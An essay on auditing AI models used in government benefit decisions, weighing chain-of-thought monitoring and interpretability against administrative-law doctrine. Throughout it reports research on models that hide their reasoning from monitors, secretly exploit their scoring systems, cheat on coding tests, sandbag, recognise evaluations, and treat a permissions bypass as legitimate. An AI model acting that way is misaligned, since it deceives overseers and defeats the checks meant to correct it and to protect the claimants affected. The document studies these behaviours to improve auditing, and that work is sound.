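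Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits even for hard tasks. A model has to write down some of its reasoning, but the text might not include the part that reveals misconduct. It is also unsettled whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

### Reasoning as a source of warnings

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor, usually another AI model, to predict something of interest about a model's behavior, such as whether the model used a hint or cheated on a programming task. A chain of thought could omit a good deal and still contain enough information for the monitor to make that prediction.

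*Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI paper behind that work, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent of the cheating and clears 90 percent of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest work, so it scores zero.

OpenAI ran thirteen tests of this kind and found that monitors almost always did much better when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. But monitors did very poorly on one test in which the models went along with a user's opinion, which fits Young's finding about deference.

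OpenAI also tried asking follow-up questions, such as whether the model had meaningfully used the hint. The original prompt, reasoning and answer stayed in the conversation, so the model could refer to them. The questions helped, but monitors learned more from the model's new reasoning than from its new answers alone. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. An auditor with a complete log could question the disability model in a similar way.

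A chain of thought is more useful to an auditor for raising suspicion than for removing it. If the reasoning behind the worker's denial mentions her surname as a reason for doubt, the auditor has a specific lead to test by rerunning the file with a different name. If it mentions only the scans, the auditor learns much less.

### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was fairly optimistic about this kind of monitoring in early 2026. In March it published the study *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The researchers gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in the reasoning. A model that cannot follow such an instruction probably cannot disguise its reasoning at will.

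The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates at controlling reasoning from 0.1 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3 percent of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Another OpenAI model, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, noted the mistake, and used it four more times.

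OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model's technical documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

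The most worrying results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they do not show that Astra evades it in ordinary use. However, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the documentation also reports a decrease in monitorability on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. It concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

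OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than its predecessor. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. That is encouraging, but if the flagging system relied on written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) suggests that the decline may continue. The study measured how well OpenAI's models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control the reasoning they do write. Models that were better at predicting text tended to need written reasoning less, and some design changes had the same effect. Further training and the use of text generated by other models could increase control. Pachocki and colleagues call these measures imperfect proxies for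 monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

Both trends weaken the case that Korbak and colleagues made in 2025. A model that can solve harder problems without writing has less need to think out loud, and one that controls its text better can more easily override its propensity to do so. The study also complicates OpenAI's earlier findings. In December 2025, the company reported no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful work, based on only two training runs. The March study had found that one form of this training greatly reduced models' control over their text.

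The design of the models may change too. Fortune (2026) reported that experts were alarmed by Astra's use of a "looped" Transformer, which can send information through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. In principle, this lets a model do more steps of reasoning without putting them into words. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning at all.

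The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Some open-weight models acknowledge planted hints more often than older models in the same family, while OpenAI's flagship has become harder to monitor. The Astra tests mostly concern misconduct by AI agents, so they are little direct evidence of how often a model would omit the real reason for denying benefits. But they are a good reason not to assume that a replacement model's reasoning will be as informative as its predecessor's.

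### Candor, and who may read the reasoning

Judges Greene and Bork protected agencies' internal discussions partly because exposure might make officials less frank. AI developers have a related worry that penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

OpenAI set out its approach to making training safer in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28, 2026. One of its guidelines is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. A grader is a program that scores the model's work during training, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scores well.

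Developers can accidentally grade a model's reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had read the reasoning in some of the training for its recent models. OpenAI offered evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis.

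In its 2025 work on monitorability, OpenAI compared the chain of thought to private human thinking, which nobody punishes. This resembles the legal rule, because courts protect advice within an agency for much the same purpose.

But the two protections work differently. An official may soften a memorandum because he expects a judge to read it. How a model writes depends mainly on its training, and a judge who reads a stored chain of thought two years later does not change the model that wrote it. OpenAI's practice restricts what developers reward but lets reviewers read the chain of thought. The company itself monitors the full record of Astra's work, including the chain of thought.

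The candor argument is therefore a poor reason to keep a model's reasoning from a court. An agency may have other reasons to withhold parts of it, such as to protect a claimant's medical details or a lawyer's advice included in the prompt. But keeping the model candid is, on its own, a weak justification for Bork's demand for independent proof of bad faith.

Exposure can do some harm, though. In the March study, telling models that someone was monitoring them increased their control over their reasoning by up to four percentage points. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend for or against showing the reasoning to users because of an indirect risk: bad publicity could push developers to train models whose reasoning merely looks safe. A court ruling that quoted an embarrassing passage could create the same pressure.

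An agency could reduce that risk with a contract that lets auditors read the reasoning and forbids the vendor to score it in training. The agency would need to check that the vendor complied, which could be difficult if the vendor trains one model for thousands of customers.

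## Inspecting a model's internal computation

The main alternative to reading a model's chain of thought is to examine its activations. An auditor with the weights and a complete log can record the activations by rerunning the model on the warehouse worker's claim. The hard part is finding out what they represent and which of them affected the result.

### From recorded numbers to a tested cause

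Recording a model's activations is fairly easy, but they are a very long list of unlabeled numbers. Reading them one at a time doesn't help much, because a single unit is usually involved in many unrelated tasks.

Researchers therefore look for patterns across many units that correspond to one concept, and they call each such pattern a feature. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that learns to represent the activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. To label a feature, researchers read the texts in which it is most active. If nearly all of those texts are about Texas, they call it the "Texas" feature.

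The next step is to trace how features affect one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues build a "replacement model" by swapping some of the original model's parts for more interpretable ones trained to imitate them. They can then draw a graph of which features strengthen or weaken others on a particular input.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. The model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to favor "Austin". A shortcut that skipped the Texas step operated alongside this route.

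None of this shows what caused the model's answer. The graph describes an imitation of the model, and the Texas features might be active only because Texas is associated with Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues therefore changed the features inside the real model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features, it named other state capitals. They had labeled the features before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

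Researchers call this last step an intervention, and it is the only one of the four steps that tests causation. It works like the surname audit, except that the auditor changes something inside the model rather than in the file.

### How a model added 36 and 59

The same study contains a clear example of a model's explanation differing from the way it computed its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it wrote that it had "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens".

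The graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the total, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other added only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The model's explanation was partly right, since it did add 6 and 9, but the graph contained no step in which it carried a 1 and added the tens. The researchers found the same features when they traced the answer in the longer conversation that included the question about method.

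An intervention on a different text supports the researchers' account of the last-digit feature. The feature was also active when the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. This test does not confirm every step in the graph for 36 plus 59.

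Lindsey and colleagues don't think the model was hiding anything. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Nisbett and Wilson described something similar in people.

The schoolbook explanation is a valid proof that the sum is 95, so a reviewer could rely on it to check the answer, but it would mislead a reviewer who wanted to predict the model's errors. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, whereas the model's approximate calculation could go wrong in other ways.

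The example is limited, though, because the model explained its answer only after giving it, like an official testifying about a decision he has already made. If it had written out the steps before answering, those steps might have helped produce the answer.

### A medical file

Lindsey and colleagues also tried a case closer to the disability claim. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in her upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, which are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

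The word "preeclampsia" was not in the description, but the model's features for it were active. According to the graph, the pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders that the model had also represented as possible diagnoses. This is good evidence that an unstated diagnosis affected the answer.

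The researchers chose this case partly because the symptoms were typical, and they say it is not a reason to trust a model's medical answers without expert supervision. In another case, about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model suggested asking about chest pain. That question would help distinguish two heart conditions, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared them.

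These examples are successful cases, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the inputs they tried. They estimate that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so the graphs include "error nodes" that account for the difference but that nobody can interpret.

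Models use a mechanism called attention to move information from one part of a text to another. These graphs take the attention patterns as given, which is another gap and would matter a good deal for a long claims file. The graphs could show that information from the consultant's report contributed to the denial, but not why the model drew on that report more than on the doctor's letter.

### The search for a hidden aim

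An auditor of a real system usually doesn't know what to look for. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested auditors under that condition in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit its scoring system and conceal this aim, then asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

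That result alone does not show that looking inside the model uncovered the hidden aim. An investigator who can search the training data may find the aim there without needing the activations.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyze data and use interpretability tools, and the agent uncovered the aim. In one example, the model's activations suggested that it recommended bottled water too often, but the agent had to run a further test to confirm that it did.

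Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did more to separate the two sources of evidence in a later study, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They built a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences, using two adapted copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The tools in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

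Agents with this tool were better than agents without it at finding the root cause of the misbehavior in Marks's model. They could find it without access to the data that had caused the misbehavior, and the researchers had not used that data to build the tool. This is fairly good evidence that access to a model's internals can add to what auditors learn from other sources, although Anthropic was testing its own method on one deliberately altered model.

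The descriptions can also contain false statements. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, the tool might wrongly report that the text mentions a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions for several neighboring points in the text. They read the descriptions for repeated themes and check important conclusions by other methods.

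### Audits with and without internal access

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two approaches on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses at the hidden behavior, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

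| What the agent could use, in addition to ordinary chat | Needs access to activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | No | 35.5% |
| Many varied openings of raw text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many samples of the model writing the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose first words another model had supplied | No | 51.6% |
| Changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

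The three best tools did not need the model's activations, but did need more control over its input than an ordinary chat window provides. A second model generated the varied inputs for each tool. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

Internal tools helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 percent to 46.9 percent when the researchers had instilled the behavior with documents describing it and used the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. With the stronger kind, the tools made the agent slightly worse on average. This is discouraging because auditors would most want to inspect models that conceal their behavior well.

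The agent often failed to use good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder identified features for competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a more capable investigator might have followed the lead. Leads are also easier to recognize when the answer is already known. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cautions that tools that look promising once investigators know which models are deceptive may not help in a blind test.

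These experiments used behaviors that researchers had planted through training. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviors that arose without such training. In one case, they asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain code containing a function that picks a random number from 2 to 11. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggest the ends of a range, although the code used them differently. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers.

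Karvonen and colleagues collected many experiments like this and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict their results. It read the original conversation and a proposed change, then estimated how likely the change was to affect the behavior. In some runs it could also take up to five readings of the activations, using a sparse autoencoder, the sentence-writing tool described above, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three improved its predictions. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

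The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the input that the researchers would change and the behavior in question. But when the change affected the behavior, the sentence-writing tool stated a causal link between the two only 0.6 percent of the time. The predictor had to guess at causes from the concepts that appeared near each other, and the tools' output sometimes misled it.

The researchers let the predictor read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to forecast. Their finding therefore supports the claim that a list of active concepts is weak evidence of cause, but it is not evidence against intervening on activations.

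It also suggests that an auditor who wants to know whether the worker's surname affected the denial can change the surname and run the model again, and that reading the activations first would probably add little. Internal evidence could be more useful for questions that changing the file can't settle. For example, Vohra and Ravikiran could not tell whether models declared a tie between identical applicants because that was the correct answer or because the models had recognized a fairness test.

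### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers already use internal evidence for such questions. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model and their tests of it. Karvonen and colleagues write that Anthropic frequently uses activation-reading tools in the evaluations for its system cards. According to one card, a model had "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". According to another, a model knew its code was concealing misbehavior.

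Such statements often imply a causal claim as well as describing what the model represented. Learning that a model treated a bypass as legitimate, for example, is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it represented the bypass as forbidden. Karvonen and colleagues say that causal claims like this should count only as "suggestive evidence" unless an experiment supports them. They add that most case studies in system cards do not compare the internal readings with what a careful reader could have learned from the transcript alone, so it is generally unclear how much the tools contributed. Anthropic's own researchers published this criticism, which is to the company's credit and makes the criticism more persuasive.

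The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release shows how these tools can help. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation the user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the sentence-writing tool had detected references to Russian before that word appeared. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to most of the explanation, which was faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language.

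The audit also looked for signs that the model recognized tests without saying so. Because nobody can check the tool's readings directly against the truth, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether they varied as expected. The tool found more signs of test recognition in evaluations than in ordinary use, and fewer when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. That supports the method in general but does not establish that a particular reading is correct.

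*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced another way to read activations, called the Jacobian lens. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, the lens estimates how much a small change in the activations would make the model more likely to write that word now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. It then ranks the words that an activation disposes the model to write, even if the model never writes them.

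They claim that these representations form a small set of concepts that the model can report and use in many kinds of reasoning, and that most of its processing goes on without them. When they suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at complex reasoning. They compare this set of concepts to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory of how information becomes available for conscious report, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

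In safety tests, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that researchers had trained to exploit biases in its scoring system, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. During some evaluations it showed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had not before. Because this last result came from an intervention, it is stronger evidence of cause than the word lists. But the lens works best for concepts that a single vocabulary item can express, and its readings from roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly uninterpretable.

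Outsiders have examined these claims more than they have confirmed them. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects invited expert responses. One of these, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), is by two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. They discussed the work with an Anthropic researcher over several rounds while the company was still revising the report, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is useful criticism, but it does not repeat the experiments.

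Fully repeating the experiments on Claude requires access to its weights, but outsiders can use public tools to try the methods on open-weight models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that Chalnev independently developed a method much like theirs. The methods therefore have some outside support, but the particular findings about Claude in Anthropic's system cards have much less.

### The claimant's age

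Suppose an expert investigates the denial of the warehouse worker's claim. She runs the model on the file 200 times, and it denies the claim 180 times. She finds an active feature that she has labeled "older claimant". When she suppresses that feature, the model denies the claim in only 60 of another 200 runs. She reports that a feature linked to the claimant's age was active and changed the result.

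The first half of her finding proves very little. The file gives the worker's age as 52, so any model that reads it competently will probably represent that age somewhere. Similarly, if a model had chosen the Memphis highway's route, an active feature for the railroad alternative would not have proved that the model seriously considered it. Caputo suggests that interpretability might one day show that a model was actually reasoning about an alternative proposed in a public comment, or reveal a pattern associated with pretext. An auditor would need more than an active feature to establish either.

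The second half is much stronger. The fall from 180 denials to 60 is far too large to be due to chance. If suppressing unrelated features of similar strength made no difference, the expert would have good evidence that the suppressed feature affects this model's decision on this file, and no one could get comparable evidence from a human examiner.

Changing the worker's age in the file would be a simpler test, but it could miss an age that the model inferred from the year she left school or the length of her work history, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a diagnosis that the description never named. An agency that deleted ages from its files might wrongly conclude that age could no longer affect the model's decisions. An intervention on the feature could detect the inferred age too.

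But her label might be wrong. The feature may respond to long careers or chronic illness, which are more common among older claimants. Lindsey and colleagues describe their labels as very rough. To test hers, the expert could check whether the feature is active for young claimants with chronic illnesses and for older ones who have just started work. She should also repeat the analysis with a new sparse autoencoder trained from a different random starting point, because this can produce different features.

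The intervention is also artificial. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by pushing them to negative values, which goes further than turning them off. If the expert did the same, the model may have processed the file as if the worker were conspicuously young instead of ignoring her age. Interventions can also fail or produce odd results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues succeeded only about half the time when they tried to change the planned rhyme in a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse". The expert could be more confident in her result if changing the age in the file affected the denials in a similar way to the intervention.

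Even a correct finding would be incomplete, because the model still denied the claim in 60 runs, so something else also counted against the worker. The finding also doesn't show that the scans were unimportant. If the expert suppressed the features for the scans, denials might fall just as much, because a denial may depend on both the scans and the worker's age, and the effects of the two causes don't have to add up to 100 percent.

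The hardest question is whether this cause was also a reason in the legal sense. Federal disability law requires the agency to consider a claimant's age, education and work experience when it decides whether she could do other work, so it isn't wrong for age to affect the result. The rules generally treat advancing age as making it harder to adjust to new work, which should help an older claimant, but here the age feature made denial more likely.

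That looks suspicious but may have an innocent explanation. The model may have treated the damage in the scans as normal wear for a 52-year-old and therefore as weaker evidence of a disabling injury. That would be a judgment about the evidence, whether or not it is medically sound. Or the model may have learned a prejudice against older claimants from its training text. Both explanations are consistent with the drop from 180 to 60, so the expert would have to trace what the age feature affected next, and test those steps too, to tell them apart.

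The answer would also affect how a court might view the notice, which said that the scans fit the consultant's report better than the doctor's letter. If age influenced how the model read the scans, the notice was incomplete but not necessarily false. If age led to the denial regardless of the scans, the stated reason was not the real one. Even then, the finding would not prove that anyone at the agency intended to discriminate or knew that the notice was wrong. The expert's experiment would show only how the model behaved, whereas the emails and testimony in the census case showed officials looking for a rationale.

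## Arguments over whether machines should be examined more closely than officials

An expert who suppresses the "older claimant" feature and counts the denials learns something that no court could learn about a human examiner, but that doesn't mean a court should allow the test. Judges have given five reasons for refusing to question officials about their thinking: respect between the branches of government, candor, the burden on officials, the unreliability of testimony about motives, and the idea that a decision belongs to an institution. Judges had human officials in mind, and each reason changes when software makes the decision.

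### The five reasons, applied to a model

Justice Frankfurter objected to Secretary Wallace's cross-examination partly because courts and agencies should respect each other's independence. A language model holds no office, and Congress has not entrusted any judgment to it. If a model is the government's instrument, as Judge McMahon held in the humanities grants case, examining it is more like testing the scales at the Kansas City Stock Yards than questioning the Secretary.

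Frankfurter also worried that a court that reviewed the findings in detail would end up deciding the rates itself, and that worry still applies when an agency uses a model. Suppose an expert finds that the disability model gives a consultant's report twice as much weight as a letter from the claimant's own doctor. A judge may think equal weight would be fairer, but the choice belongs to the agency unless a statute or regulation settles it. This limits what the judge should do with the finding, but it is a weak reason to keep the finding out of court.

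Protecting candor is a weak reason to shield a model from examination, because training shapes what the model writes far more than any later reader does. The concern applies more strongly to the people who build and test the model. An agency's engineer might write in an internal report that the latest version still mishandles handwritten evidence. If she expects a challenger's lawyer to read this aloud in court, she may test less thoroughly or put less in writing. A rule that opens the model to examination will probably open such reports too, and the usual arguments about privilege apply to them because people wrote them.

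A Secretary who spends a day in a deposition loses a day of work, whereas an auditor can run a copy of a model without interrupting the original. But an expert investigation of the model can be expensive and still fail to explain its answer. The warehouse worker cannot pay for one, and the agency could reasonably object to paying for one on every claim. This is an argument for inspecting a system once on behalf of everyone it affects, and for trying cheaper tests first.

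Testimony is unreliable, which is a good reason to distrust a model's own account of its decision, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it added two numbers. Intervening on the model's features avoids this problem because it is an experiment and doesn't rely on the model's account. But Justice Brewer also wanted evidence that both sides could contest. Evidence from inside a model meets that standard if the challenger's expert can run the same version on the same file. If only the vendor has the weights, and its expert testifies that the claimant's age made no difference, the court is again hearing testimony about something that nobody else could observe.

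The institutional argument partly applies to machines too. The people who chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided how staff should use its answers all contributed to the denial. An auditor who examined only the model's activations would see only part of that process, just as a lawyer who deposed a single commissioner would see only part of a commission's decision.

But when one model replaces many officials, any prejudice it has works like an unpublished rule, because it affects every claim. In an agency with forty examiners, one examiner's prejudice affects only his own cases. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* similarly argues that the design of software that guides officials' work can determine outcomes across many cases without the public notice and comment that American law requires for rules. The design also affects what enters the record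 that a court later reads. Courts have always been more willing to examine a rule than the private thoughts of the person applying it. This is probably the best reason to examine a model more closely than an examiner, and it doesn't depend on whether models have minds.

### When an adequate reason is enough

Even if the reasons against looking inside a model are weak, a court still needs a reason to look. In much of administrative law it has none, because an agency's decision is lawful if its stated reason is good enough, whatever caused the decision.

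Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, base their defense of government algorithms on this point. They distinguish "fishbowl transparency," where the public can see what the government is doing and what information it holds, from "reasoned transparency," where the government explains why it acted. They think opaque algorithms mainly threaten reasoned transparency, since an agency may not be able to say why a program produced a particular result.

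They answer that the law requires a justification, not an account of how the decision came about, such as a historian or journalist would give. They quote the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's remark that "description is not justification" and cite the 1938 *Morgan* decision for the rule that courts do not probe an official's mental processes.

Coglianese and Lehr also point out how little the law can require of officials. Under rational basis review, the most lenient constitutional test, the government never has to give its actual reason if someone can find a legitimate one. Agencies usually don't have to explain why they inspected one business and not another. For arbitrary-and-capricious review, they cite Adrian Vermeule's count of 64 Supreme Court cases since 1982, of which the agency won more than 90 percent. Vermeule published that figure in 2016, before the Court ruled against the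 government in the DACA and census cases.

They test their argument on the hardest case for it, an algorithm whose output is the only basis for a decision, even if an official formally approves that output without an independent reason for it. They conclude that an agency can still satisfy the law by explaining the algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning.

One of their examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016). A Wisconsin judge had consulted a computer-generated risk score when sentencing a defendant, and the company that produced the score kept its method of weighing the factors a trade secret. The defendant argued that this secrecy denied him due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that he could check the accuracy of the inputs because the company had released the full list of variables and the score used only his own answers and public data about his criminal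 history.

Checking the inputs is useful, but it would not have helped a defendant who complained that the formula gave one input too much weight. The software in *Loomis* apparently did not use machine learning, so the case only indirectly supports using systems that even their developers find hard to explain.

The larger difficulty is that an explanation of "purpose, design and basic functioning" conveys less about a language model than about the prediction systems common in 2019. Developers of those systems usually chose a specific outcome to predict, such as whether a restaurant would fail an inspection, and critics could argue about that choice. A language model's developers mostly trained it to predict text and follow instructions, and they may never have thought about disability claims. An agency could describe such a model accurately at the level Coglianese and Lehr have in mind and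 say almost nothing about how it weighs a scan against a doctor's letter. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a student note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that machine learning may create new problems for arbitrary-and-capricious review even when agencies use it to write general rules.

The argument from justification fails outright when the law forbids a consideration. If an examiner denies a claim because of the claimant's race, the denial is unlawful even if the scans would have justified it. A sound reason for the decision would not have answered the complaints of the teacher in *Mt. Healthy* or the developer in *Arlington Heights*, because they were complaining about what had actually motivated the decision-maker.

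Coglianese and Lehr accept that courts can step in when an agency chooses its targets on discriminatory grounds, and that an agency would break the law if it concealed its use of an algorithm and had no valid independent reason for its decision. They set deliberate abuse aside because a dishonest government doesn't need machine learning to behave badly. That is a fair point about dishonest agencies, but an honest one can have the same problem. It could describe its model's purpose and design truthfully while the model, without anyone's knowledge, counted certain surnames against claimants.

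Even then, the auditor should usually change the surnames and see whether the decisions change before looking inside the model. Internal evidence becomes more valuable when the model can infer a claimant's ethnicity from the rest of her file.

### Are people asking too much of machines?

Defenders of government AI often reply to complaints about opacity by pointing out that human minds are opaque too. In *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report for the federal Administrative Conference of the United States, Coglianese argues that critics should compare algorithms with existing human decision-making, rather than with an ideal that no government meets. He notes that officials get tired, forget things and have biases, and that it can be difficult to work out how a group reached its decision.

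The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues made a similar case in 2019. They thought people were holding automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly from overestimating how transparent human decisions are. People justify their actions by citing their beliefs and aims, not their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues argued that explanations of algorithmic decisions should generally take the same form, so regulators should not insist on an account of the system's inner architecture.

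Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, thinks the comparison with human black boxes "misses the mark". The law requires officials to give reasons precisely because nobody can see into their minds and everyone knows they are prone to error and bias. Those reasons need not describe their thought processes accurately. When a large institution makes a decision, there is no single mind to describe.

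She argues that giving reasons is useful in other ways. Somebody who has to explain a rule may notice a gap in it. Outsiders can criticize the explanation, and officials who expect criticism have an incentive to choose rules they can defend. She quotes another writer's line that "hypocrisy has a civilising force". Even an official with bad motives has to find a reason he can state in public, which rules out some decisions. Officials who give reasons also treat the people affected as citizens who can judge for themselves.

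Several of these benefits require the person writing the reasons to be able to change the decision. This weakens the argument that, because officials' reasons were never meant to be descriptions, a model that writes a good justification provides everything that courts got from officials. An examiner who cannot write a convincing denial may decide to approve the claim. In the humanities grants case, ChatGPT had to give its answer before its explanation, so writing the explanation could not have changed the answer. A model that reasons before it answers may get some of the benefit of writing reasons, particularly on hard tasks, but the experiments with planted hints are a reason not to assume it.

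Strandburg is also concerned about the people who use a tool. A judge can apply a fixed blood-alcohol limit without knowing why the legislature chose it, but he can't sensibly decide whether to depart from a recommended sentence unless he understands the reasons behind it. Similarly, if an examiner sees only a recommendation to deny the worker's claim, he can't tell whether the model took her doctor's letter into account, so he may count the letter twice or not at all.

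Strandburg doesn't conclude that agencies must reveal the inner workings of every model. Much about an automated tool is easy to explain, such as where its training data came from, what outcome it predicts and how its developers tested it. For instance, a judge deciding on bail may want to know whether a defendant will commit a serious crime, while the available data cover arrests for any crime. Anyone can understand that mismatch without looking inside the program. Strandburg thinks this kind of information can serve many of the purposes that explanations traditionally serve, though not in every setting. Her position is therefore closer to Coglianese and Lehr's than her reply to the black-box argument might suggest.

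Other writers have defended a double standard more directly. Jocelyn Maclure argued in 2021 that comparing one human mind with one neural network ignores the institutions in which people reason. A benefits examiner works with colleagues and supervisors, and someone else hears any appeal. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues in 2022 that, in some situations, algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people, and they applied this argument to automated transport.

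Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, worries that AI systems can go wrong in unfamiliar ways. He argues that their opacity and reliance on nonintuitive correlations threaten core values of administrative law, including the principle that officials judge people individually. Lawyers know from long experience of human failings to ask about deadlines, politics and race, but a model might respond to something no lawyer would think of, such as the page layout one chain of clinics uses for its letters. An auditor who changes one fact at a time will find this only if she happens to test the layout.

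Bell's worry is a reason to examine models more thoroughly, but it doesn't show that looking at activations is the best way to do it. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, the tools that helped most to uncover unknown behavior varied the model's input.

Much of the disagreement comes from assuming that the same standard requires the same kind of evidence. Zerilli and colleagues are right that a claimant usually needs a reason she can understand and dispute, whether a person or a machine decided her case, and a list of active features would not give her one. But a reviewer also wants some assurance that the decision-maker is reliable, and the best evidence for that can differ between people and machines. Rerunning a model on altered files is an easy and informative test, and it would be strange to forgo it just to treat the two alike.

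### Deference to an audit

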